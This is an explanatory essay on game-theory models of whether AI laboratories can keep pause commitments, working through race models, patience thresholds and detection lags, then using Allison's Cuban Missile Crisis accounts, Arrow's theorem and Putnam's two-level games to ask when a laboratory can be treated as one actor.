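# AI laboratories as coalitions: which game-theory predictions about pause commitments hold up

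## How race models treat an AI laboratory and what they predict about pauses

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made some form of promise to stop or slow down if the work becomes too dangerous. Whether a company can keep such a promise while its competitors continue is a question in game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Formal models of an "AI race" go back to at least 2013, and several of the most detailed appeared in 2026. Almost all of them treat a company as one person with one set of wishes, and under that assumption they give fairly definite predictions about which promises companies will keep.

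A laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company or a division of one that trains the most capable AI models. A pause commitment is a laboratory's public promise to stop or delay training or releasing models under stated conditions. A pause is lone if a laboratory stops while its rivals continue, and mutual if rival laboratories stop at the same time, each on condition that the others do. Pacing is milder than either because laboratories only slow their gains in capability, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that training would go on but that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it.

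In the unitary rational-actor model, a laboratory has one consistent set of preferences and picks the best action for them, given what it expects its rivals to do. Modellers usually assume that the laboratory cares about profit or its chance of finishing first, but a laboratory that cared only about human survival could be just as unitary and rational. Executives, staff, investors and partners may in fact want different things, but modellers leave out this disagreement to get answers that anyone can calculate.

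### A pause game with two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each decide in every period whether to pause or continue, and each learns the other's choice only afterwards. The payoffs represent whatever the laboratories care about.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A continues | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

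If the game lasts only one period, A and B both continue. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Continuing is therefore better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so each gets 1, although each would have received 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* lists the usual names for its four payoffs: the temptation (5), the reward (3), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). Axios also used the label in the headline of a July 2026 report on growing support within the industry for a joint slowdown, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

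Repetition changes the answer. Let δ (delta) be the discount factor, the weight that a laboratory puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 today. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the game will end before the next period comes. Now let both laboratories follow the rule "pause until the other continues, then continue for ever", which game theorists call a grim trigger. A laboratory that keeps to the pause gets 3 in every period, which is worth

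3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ).

A laboratory that breaks the pause gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period, since its rival has resumed for good. That is worth

5 + δ/(1−δ).

Keeping the pause is at least as good when 3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ). Multiplying through by 1−δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

This number is the patience threshold, the lowest discount factor at which a mutual pause holds. At δ = 0.6, the pause is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, so the pause holds. At δ = 0.4, the pause is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the pause fails.

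The mutual pause depends entirely on each laboratory's threat to resume if the other does. If A paused whatever B did, B would continue and get 5 in every period. The threat is believable because once B has resumed, A gets 1 by resuming too and 0 by staying paused. For the same reason, two laboratories that each expect the other to continue will both continue, however patient they are. A discount factor above 0.5 therefore makes a mutual pause possible but does not guarantee it.

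Small changes to the game move the threshold in ways that recur in the larger models. If B can work in secret for k periods before A notices, B collects 5 for k periods instead of one, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. A lag of two periods raises the threshold to 0.71, and a lag of three raises it to 0.79. Increasing the temptation payoff from 5 to 9 also raises the threshold, to (9−3)/(9−1) = 0.75.

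Danger seems to have the opposite effect. If every period in which either laboratory continues carries a one-in-five chance of an accident that wipes out both laboratories' payoffs for that period, the expected temptation payoff falls from 5 to 4, the expected punishment payoff falls from 1 to 0.8, and the threshold falls to (4−3)/(4−0.8), or about 0.31. Once the chance of an accident exceeds 40 percent, continuing alone has an expected payoff below 3, so neither laboratory would cheat on a mutual pause even if the game lasted for a single period. The game is then a stag hunt, in which both pausing and both continuing are stable, but the players lack assurance about each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* bases its argument on this change. In the essay's version, a player who regards doom as nine times as bad as winning is good is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma once the chance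 of doom exceeds 10 percent.

Executives' support for a joint pause does not show whether their laboratories are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was willing in January 2026 to advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and with Amodei, who agreed. In both games, a mutual pause is better than a mutual race. The games differ in whether a laboratory would cheat once its rival had paused.

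### Trading safety for speed

So far "continue" has been a single option, although a laboratory can continue carefully or carelessly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres its model on that choice. The paper circulated as a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. Later modellers still build on it or dispute it.

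Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability s; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins far more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

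How much safety will a team give up? Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. Suppose that a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e. The price is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n among n equal teams, so the price is ε/n. The team stops trimming where gain and price are equal, at

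s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, the same balancing gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. The leader always wins, and sets its safety at Δ/e, just low enough that undercutting is not worth the risk to the runner-up. The leader can therefore choose full safety when it is far ahead, but gives up nearly all of it when a rival is close behind.

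With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows anything, one in three when teams know only themselves, and five in twelve when everyone knows everything. Armstrong and his co-authors present this as an example of an information hazard, a case in which people would be better off not knowing. Private knowledge becomes more dangerous than public knowledge when e and μ are both 0.5, where their formulas give 50 percent under ignorance, 78 percent under private knowledge and 67 percent under public knowledge. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but making private knowledge public can help when enmity is lower and skill counts for little. More enmity raises the danger, and in most settings so do more teams.

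The model's predictions depend heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) replaced that rule with one under which a small lead only improves a team's odds. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly settles the outcome. In noisier races, public information tends to be safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Technical progress is noisy enough that this version looks closer to a real race.

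Neither version of the model includes a pause. The nearest equivalent is full safety, and each team chooses its safety level only once. A team cannot promise restraint on the condition that others do the same, because there is no later move in which to punish those who don't. Armstrong and his co-authors mention agreements that would move teams away from the equilibrium, but nothing in the model would enforce them.

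### Racing past a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) adds the missing later moves. Time runs continuously, and each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which it can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The threshold could represent, for example, the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are.

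No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. When that firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time, which stays level or rises as the leader moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) in its own capability and shrinks at rate β (beta) in its rival's, with α larger than β. When both firms advance together at full speed, each firm's profit therefore grows at rate α−β.

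Start with the two firms level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they move at speed g, run no risk, and see profits grow at g(α−β). With a discount rate r (a high r means impatience), the value of this future per unit of current profit is

1/(r − g(α−β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, but a disaster may cut them off. With a constant hazard λ (lambda) the value is

1/(r − (α−β) + λ).

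Comparing the two denominators shows that pacing pays each firm at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β).

The hazard must be at least as large as the extra profit growth from racing. When the hazard changes during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. With g = 0.5 and α−β = 0.2, the effective hazard must be at least 0.1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year and the hazard is constant, a hazard of 0.1 means about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing.

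A second cutoff is (1−g)α. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions, shown here with the example values α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

| Effective hazard | In the illustration | Stable behaviour from a level start on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.1 | Racing; permanent joint pacing cannot last |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
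| Above (1−g)α | Above 0.25 | Pacing is stable; racing at all times is not |

In the low region, a firm can always get at least the payoff of a joint race by racing. It sets the frontier itself, so its risk is the same as in a joint race, and its rival can at best match its position. If racing is worth more than pacing, at least one firm will stop pacing.

The middle region matters most for promises. Both firms would rather pace (at the lower cutoff they are indifferent), but a firm cannot bring that about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing. Slowing gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, so the leader would not choose to slow.

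In the high region, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows, because the reduction in danger is worth more than the lead it loses. But if the firms start too far above the threshold, they keep racing, because they would lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up.

These results come from strategies that depend only on where the firms stand now. Fudenberg and Koh also examine the grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one departs and then both race forever. As long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, the trigger works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. This condition looks more lenient than the patience threshold of the two-laboratory game because the rival responds faster. In the two-laboratory game, a cheat gets 5 for a full period before the rival reacts. In continuous time the rival reacts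 at once, so the comparison is just between 3 from pacing and 1 from racing.

Firms are again tempted to race when their rivals cannot react instantly. In a further version of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds up a lasting lead of (1−g) times the lag before its rival can respond. Pacing fails at any lag in the low region and survives any lag in the high region. Between the two, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag, which rises with the hazard. With the illustrative values above, a discount rate of 0.3 and a constant hazard, the maximum lag is zero at a hazard of 0.1, about 1.8 units of time at 0.15, and about 4.6 at 0.2.

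### Why the two models disagree about transparency

Armstrong and his co-authors find that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, and suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators such as METR watch their internal progress. These findings do not conflict, because they concern different information.

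In the 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rivals are just before it makes its only choice. It can use this knowledge only to work out how much safety it can give up and still win. In the 2026 model, the firms know they start level, so they have nothing to learn about relative strength. Each instead watches whether the other has sped up. Detecting this early shortens the time in which a firm can gain by cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh similarly observe that the question of observing and responding does not arise in a static race such as Armstrong's.

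For a promise to pause, information about conduct matters more, because a pause lasts over time and a rival can end it, but more information is not always better. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop, each unsure whether its rival is the type that would ever stop. When news of a stop travels very slowly, racing can sustain itself until disaster comes. Faster news eventually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can do harm at first, because each firm becomes tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped.

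Other models from 2026 also account for the structure of the industry. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses illustrative numbers for a race among three laboratories and calculates that restraint by one laboratory would reduce risk only 27 percent as much as a rule binding all three.

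### Seven predictions

Taken together, the simple game and the larger models yield seven claims about pauses. Some of them follow more securely than others.

1. No laboratory pauses alone if that costs it ground. In the two-laboratory game a lone pause brings 0 where continuing would bring 1. The larger models allow exceptions. Fudenberg and Koh's leader slows down alone when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a firm with a credible commitment to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's calculation the rivals do slow, but only part of the way: when one laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing, the others go from 50 percent of their computing power to 35.

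2. A mutual pause holds if the laboratories are patient and can see defection. The patience threshold of 0.5 expresses the first condition, and its rise to 0.71 with a two-period lag expresses the second. Patience does less work in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It favours pacing when the hazard climbs as firms move further beyond safety, since patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stretch. With a constant hazard it leaves both cutoffs where they were.

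3. The threat to resume is what holds a mutual pause together. Gan shows what happens without one. His laboratories each settle on a fixed share of computing power for research and never revise it, so nobody can answer a cheat, and he concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The prediction belongs to moderately dangerous races. Where the danger is great enough to make the game a stag hunt, a laboratory has no wish to cheat on a partner that has paused, and the threat is idle.

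4. Greater danger makes pauses likelier. The accident version of the two-laboratory game and the three regions of Fudenberg and Koh both point this way. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, denies it. In his winner-takes-all race a catastrophe would strike both players whoever caused it, so its cost appears on both sides of the choice between waiting and deploying, and cancels out. Making the catastrophe worse then deters nobody, and only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. The dispute turns on whether a laboratory's own restraint changes the odds of disaster. For Tan the rival's advance is the default, so restraint buys no safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader sets the frontier, and when it slows, the danger stops growing or recedes until the other firm overtakes it. Prediction 4 is therefore the least secure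 of the seven, and it should fit best where one or two laboratories are clearly in front.

5. Hidden capabilities make pauses less likely. A laboratory that can train a stronger model in private, and show it to the world only months later, has those months in which to build a lead. Among the models that let rivals respond to each other, none points the other way outright, although *Racing to Ruin* has its awkward middle range in which faster detection can do harm.

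6. A bigger reward for being first makes pauses less likely. Raising the temptation from 5 to 9 lifted the patience threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. Gan's figures are starker. His three laboratories run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe when the commercial prize depends on arriving early, and a 12 percent risk when it is a lottery that speed cannot influence. Those numbers assume a very dangerous technology from the outset. When he lowers the risk at full speed to 25 percent, the contest for the prize accounts for less of the harm, though the direction is the same.

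7. A chief executive's pledge is the laboratory's pledge, and it stands while payoffs are unchanged. No modeller proves this one, because it is the unitary assumption in other words. If a laboratory has a single set of preferences, it makes no difference who announces what they are. Nor does the announcement add anything to the payoffs. At most it tells rivals which of two stable outcomes to expect, which can be valuable in the middle region, where pacing and racing are both on offer. After that, only a change in the payoffs, in patience or in what a laboratory can see of its rivals gives it a reason to go back on its word. A laboratory that dropped a pledge while all of these stood still would be doing something that the model has no way to explain.

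## When a group of people can be modelled as one actor

Governments, too, sometimes drop pledges or take steps that no sensible person in their place would have taken. In the 1960s most foreign policy scholars still explained a state's actions by looking for the goal it was pursuing. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, thought they were missing a good deal. To show how much, he explained the Cuban Missile Crisis in three different ways, first in a 1969 article and then in a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*.

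### Three accounts of one blockade

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy debated what to do for most of a week with a committee of advisers, the ExCom, and then announced a naval blockade of the island. By the end of the month the Soviet Union had agreed to remove the missiles. Allison asked, among other things, why the Americans chose a blockade.

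Graham Allison's first account of the Cuban missile crisis applies the unitary rational-actor model to a state instead of a laboratory. It treats the United States as one rational chooser with six options: do nothing, protest through diplomats, approach Castro in secret, invade, bomb the missile sites, or blockade. Inaction would have made American promises look worthless. An invasion would have set American troops against some 20,000 Soviet ones, and bombing might have missed some of the missiles while killing Russians. A blockade was firm but left the next move to the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, and any clash would happen at sea near the American coast, where the United States was strongest. In this account, the United States chose the blockade because it was the best option available.

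In the second account, which is about organizations and their routines, leaders can choose only among things their organizations already know how to do. Kennedy and most of the ExCom at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. But the Air Force started from an existing plan for a much bigger attack and talked of 500 sorties. Its manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, so its planners could not promise to hit them all. Moving the missiles would in fact have taken six days, but by the time anyone checked, Kennedy had settled on the blockade.

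Allison's third account treats a government's action as the result of bargaining among officials, which may be something none of them set out to get. Many officials supported the air strike, but the three advisers the president trusted most opposed it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared a nuclear war. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, could not bear the thought of the United States launching a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and counsel, sided with them.

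Someone studying an AI laboratory would look for different evidence under each of the three accounts. Suppose a laboratory delays a model by two months. Under the first account, the researcher would ask what the laboratory gained by waiting, and under the second, what its release procedure required. Under the third, the researcher would ask who argued for and against the delay, and what each side could threaten to do.

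### A laboratory that cannot rank its own options

Allison's officials disagreed, but a group whose members disagree can still have a settled view. Sometimes, however, a group has no consistent preferences even when every member does.

A hypothetical laboratory has three factions, groups with their own goals and some power over what the laboratory does. It has a new model and can continue (train and sell as before), keep the model for internal use only, or pause. The factions rank these options as follows.

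| | Investors | Executives | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Continue | Internal use only | Pause |
| Middle | Internal use only | Pause | Continue |
| Worst | Pause | Continue | Internal use only |

Each of these rankings is reasonable. The investors want revenue or, failing that, a model that speeds up research. The executives want to keep their lead without the risks of a public release. The staff would prefer to stop, and their last choice is a powerful model that nobody outside the laboratory can examine.

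Now suppose that any two factions can together carry a decision, and let them vote on the options in pairs.

- Continue against internal use only: investors and staff prefer to continue, so continue wins by two to one.
- Internal use only against pause: investors and executives prefer internal use, so internal use wins by two to one.
- Pause against continue: executives and staff prefer to pause, so pause wins by two to one.

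The laboratory prefers continuing over internal use, internal use over pausing, and pausing over continuing, so whatever it does, a majority would rather do something else. No set of payoffs can represent these preferences, as the two-laboratory game requires. Continuing would need a higher payoff than internal use, internal use a higher payoff than pausing, and pausing a higher payoff than continuing, which is impossible.

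In practice, someone has to decide the order in which the group votes on the options. The group might first vote between two of them, then between the winner and the remaining option.

| First vote | Winner | Then faces | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or internal use | Continue | Pause | Pause |
| Internal use or pause | Internal use | Continue | Continue |
| Pause or continue | Pause | Internal use | Internal use only |

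The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. An outsider who saw only the result might mistake it for what the laboratory wanted.

Factions that look ahead may vote against the option they prefer in a pair if doing so leads to a better final result. Suppose the first vote is between continue and internal use, and the winner faces pause. The investors can see that continue would lose to pause, their worst outcome, while internal use would beat pause. They therefore vote for internal use in the first round, and the laboratory ends up there instead of pausing. The order of votes still determines the outcome, but a chair who wants a pause must now open with internal use against pause.

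The puzzle is old. Condorcet worked on such problems in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts him among the founders of the field. A natural response is to blame majority voting and look for a better method. In the middle of the twentieth century the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this search cannot fully succeed. His question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) puts it, was which procedures there are for getting from people's individual preferences to one collective ordering. Suppose that there are at least three options, and ask four things of a procedure:

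- It gives a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings happen to be.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

By Arrow's theorem, no procedure meets all four demands. Majority voting fails the first, as the cycle shows. Awarding points avoids cycles but fails the third. If each faction's first choice gets two points, its second choice one point and its last choice none, the three options tie at three points each. If the staff then come to prefer internal use to continuing, internal use rises to four points and moves ahead of pause, which still has three, although no faction has changed how it ranks those two options.

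Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but majority voting works well for many of them. The economist Duncan Black showed that it works when people can place the options along a line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Here, the line would have continue at one end, pause at the other and internal use in the middle. If the staff ranked internal use second instead of last, everyone would fit this pattern, and internal use would beat both alternatives whatever the order of voting. In the original rankings, each option is some faction's worst, so whichever one goes in the middle, some faction likes the middle least. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same observation about Condorcet's example, where no ordering of the options makes all three people fit. Cycles are therefore unlikely in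 a laboratory whose factions disagree only about how cautious to be, but they become possible when some factions consider the compromise the worst option.

### Why treating a laboratory as one actor often works

Economists have long known that people within firms disagree, but most still treat each firm as a single actor. Milton Friedman gave the best-known reason in 1953. He wrote that a good billiards player shoots as if he could solve the equations that govern the balls, so we can predict his shots well by assuming that he does solve them. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they maximized profit, however they make decisions, and that economists should judge this assumption by its predictions.

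Friedman expected those predictions to succeed because of competition. A firm that strays too far from profit, whether on principle or by mistake, loses money and eventually closes, so the survivors behave like profit maximizers even if none of them calculated how to maximize profit. This argument works well for corner shops but is weaker for AI laboratories, because selection needs many firms and many rounds. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, patient investors can keep an unprofitable one alive for years, and an occasion for a serious pause may arise only once or twice in a laboratory's life. So although competition may weed out laboratories that are always slow, it has had very little opportunity to remove those that handle a pause badly.

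A better defence is hierarchy. If one person can decide for everyone, the group has that person's preferences, which are presumably consistent. This gives up Arrow's fourth demand. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, made this case against Allison. He argued that a president picks the heads of the departments, dismisses those who disagree too much, decides who may speak to him and has a large say in everyone's budget. His advisers' views are not independent of his own, because he chose them. Departments make policy by themselves only where the president is not paying attention. Kennedy gave the missile crisis almost all his attention in October 1962, and he overruled the ExCom when it decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site after the loss of a spy plane.

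Some of Allison's evidence also looks weaker after Krasner's criticism. Allison emphasised a ten-day delay in photographing western Cuba, during which the CIA and the Air Force quarrelled over whose pilots should fly. Krasner attributes only five of those days to the quarrel and the rest to engine failure and the weather. Officials did not reliably speak for their departments either. The defence secretary was among the most cautious people in the discussions, while Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to any department.

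Krasner concedes that Allison is more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they make them. Kennedy ordered the Navy to draw the blockade in from 800 miles to 500 to give Khrushchev more time to think, and the Navy seems to have been slow to comply. It was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy knew that it had met any Soviet vessels. Even a leader with undisputed authority may therefore get something other than what he ordered. For a laboratory, the risk that a pause won't be carried out as ordered probably depends on the kind of pause. An executive can more easily check that one huge training run has stopped than that hundreds of researchers have stopped running small experiments.

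He also had a moral objection. If decisions result from the machinery of government, nobody is to blame for them, and he suspected that leaders would rather appear powerless than immoral. The same suspicion applies to heads of laboratories who say they have no choice because of the race.

Twenty years later, Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argued that Allison had never tested the rational model fairly. His rational state chooses once, with no uncertainty and usually with one goal, and the model doesn't properly account for how the other side might respond. A serious version would use game theory, in which rational players can easily reach results that none of them wanted, as the two laboratories do in the one-period pause game. A bad outcome is therefore not evidence that the players were divided or confused.

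Bendor and Hammond also doubt that the ExCom did much bargaining. Its members may all have wanted the same thing and disagreed about how to get it, and people in that position try to persuade one another before they start trading favours. Kennedy and his closest advisers favoured the blockade in the end, so it hardly counts as an unintended result. A president might bargain with people he can dismiss if they have powerful friends elsewhere, for example in Congress, or if they know things that he does not. He can reduce that second advantage by paying attention and by asking several people the same question. Senior researchers at an AI laboratory have both kinds of leverage, because rivals would gladly hire them and they understand what a new model can do long before the directors or the investors do.

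A hierarchy can also have an agenda problem. Bendor and Hammond point out that an organization's structure affects who compares which proposals, and in what order, much as an agenda does in a legislature. Suppose the executives in the earlier example have the final say, but a committee below them first chooses between continuing and internal use. If the committee's members think like the investors and the staff, they will reject internal use. The executives will then compare continuing with pausing and choose to pause, which is only their second choice, even though they have full authority.

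Allison rewrote his book with Philip Zelikow in 1999. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition still did not explain the crisis and left some of the old conceptual problems unresolved. The three accounts remain useful mainly as a list of places to look for an explanation, but they provide no rule for deciding which account fits a given case.

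The idea that leaders can simply decide has come back in arguments about AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all described AI as a grave danger, and all four are clever, well connected and very powerful. If they met and agreed to a mutual pause, the argument goes, they could surely win over the others they needed, including China's leader, and work out how to check on one another. In that case, talk of an irresistible arms race would be an excuse for not trying.

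One reply is that much of their power depends on investors and staff, who follow a chief executive partly because he delivers progress and may stop following him when he no longer does. A president can dismiss his cabinet, but a chief executive answers to a board that can dismiss him. Staff and partners can in turn reverse the board's decision, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023. Some founders control their companies outright and have more freedom to act. The reply narrows the question but does not refute the argument. Anyone who says that the four could not deliver a pause should be able to say who would stop them and how.

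### Divided, high-minded or unthinking

Critics of the unitary model tend to conflate three objections: that a laboratory is not one actor, that it has goals other than profit or victory, and that it does not calculate. Any of these can be true without the others, and each undermines a different part of the model.

Unusual goals are the least serious problem for modelling a laboratory as one actor. If laboratory A in the two-laboratory game counts breaking its word as a loss of 3, its payoff for continuing while B pauses falls from 5 to 2. Keeping the pause is worth 3, so A will not cheat on a partner that pauses, however impatient it is. The payoffs have changed, but A is still a single player choosing the best action. As Bendor and Hammond stress, rational choice theory allows an actor to have several goals, so long as it can weigh them against each other. Evidence that a laboratory gave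 up money for safety is therefore evidence against the assumption that laboratories seek only profit, but it does not show that the laboratory is divided.

The patience threshold is meaningful only if a laboratory compares this period's gain with later losses. A laboratory may instead follow a routine, copy its rivals or repeat what it did last time. Bendor and Hammond criticize Allison for assuming that simple rules produce simple behaviour, and one of their counterexamples fits the pause game. A laboratory that pauses first and then copies its rival's previous move will pause indefinitely if the rival follows the same rule, but only once if the rival always continues. Someone who saw only its moves might mistake this rule for a subtle strategy.

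Division within a laboratory is the objection that bears on the seventh prediction, that a chief executive's pledge is the laboratory's pledge. A group can be divided without anyone in it being irrational, as in the voting cycle, where every faction knows what it wants and pursues it sensibly. Conversely, a company under one founder may be united and still act out of habit.

### When disunity changes the outcome

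All organizations contain disagreement, and no model can account for all of it. Bendor and Hammond criticize Allison's bargaining account for allowing so many influences, down to officials' personalities, that it explains very little. Disagreement is a serious problem for the single-actor model only when all three of these conditions hold: factions rank the available options differently, nobody can impose a choice, and the winners cannot compensate the losers.

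The first condition concerns how people rank the options, whatever their reasons. Investors who fear lawsuits and researchers who fear catastrophe may both want to delay the same model, and the laboratory will then behave as one actor. When people rank the options differently, it helps to know whether they differ in their goals or their beliefs. If staff want to pause because they think a model is dangerous, and executives want to continue because they think it is safe, a convincing test could end the dispute, but it would not do so if they disagreed about how much danger is worth accepting.

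Job titles are a poor guide to who can impose a choice on the group. It is better to ask who could reverse the decision, and what would happen if the people who had to carry it out refused. The answer may differ between options, since a leader may be able to stop a training run but not to keep it stopped for a year.

Compensation takes a little arithmetic. Suppose that laboratory A consists of investors and staff, who divide its payoffs in the two-laboratory game like this.

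| | Investors | Staff | Laboratory A in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both laboratories pause | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A continues, B pauses | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both laboratories continue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The investors' and staff's payoffs add up to those of the original game, which has a patience threshold of 0.5, so a laboratory acting as one actor keeps the pause at a discount factor of 0.6. But at that discount factor, the investors get 2.5 from keeping the pause and 4.75 from cheating. Their own patience threshold is (4−1)/(4−0.5), or about 0.86. The staff get 5 from keeping the pause and 1.75 from cheating.

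If the two groups can make a deal, the pause survives even when the investors have the final say. The investors would lose 2.25 by pausing and the staff would gain 3.25, so a staff pay cut worth between those two amounts over time would leave both groups better off. But a deal may be impossible, because staff who promise to work for less can leave for a rival next year, and the investors know it. In other cases the losing group will not accept compensation, as when researchers object to a release on moral grounds. Without a deal, investors who have the final say break the pause at a discount factor of 0.6, even though the laboratory's total payoffs, patience and rival are the same as in the case where it kept its word.

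## OpenAI, November 2023: a board decision that staff and partners reversed

In that last example, the investors could break the pause because they had the final say. Usually no single faction has the final say, and a leader who makes a promise to outsiders needs several groups at home to go along with it. Heads of government are regularly in this position, which *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes as a two-level game. The leader bargains with other leaders at one table, and the people whose support the leader needs to carry out a deal sit at the other.

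Putnam calls their assent ratification, whether or not it involves a formal vote. The United States Senate can reject an agreement by voting, and trade unions can block an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund by refusing to cooperate. A leader's win-set is all the agreements that would get enough support at home if people could only say yes or no. Two leaders can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make deals more likely.

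### How long a pause can a laboratory agree to?

Suppose laboratory A is negotiating a mutual pause with laboratory B. A's executives would accept a pause of up to 8 weeks, its staff up to 12 and its investors up to 4. B thinks a very short pause is useless, so it will join only if the pause lasts at least 6 weeks.

| Length of pause | A's executives | A's staff | A's investors | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
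| 4 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 weeks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 weeks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 weeks | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If all three factions must agree, A's win-set ends at 4 weeks and there is no deal. If any two are enough, the executives and staff can approve any pause of up to 8 weeks, and the laboratories can agree on one of 6 to 8 weeks. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases. An outsider who treated A as a single actor would conclude in the first case that A opposed a six-week pause, even though two of its three factions favoured it.

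A small win-set can also help a negotiator. Suppose two factions are enough to approve a deal, B wants the longest pause it can get, and A's executives prefer a short one. B can hold out for 8 weeks because it knows A can accept them. If all three factions must agree and the investors' limit is 6 weeks, A's executives can truthfully tell B that the investors will refuse anything longer. B must then choose between 6 weeks and nothing, so A gets the shorter pause it wanted. But if the investors' limit returns to 4 weeks, the same rule leaves the two laboratories with no deal. Putnam credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede. Leaders therefore have a reason to exaggerate internal opposition, which gives the other side a reason to disbelieve them.

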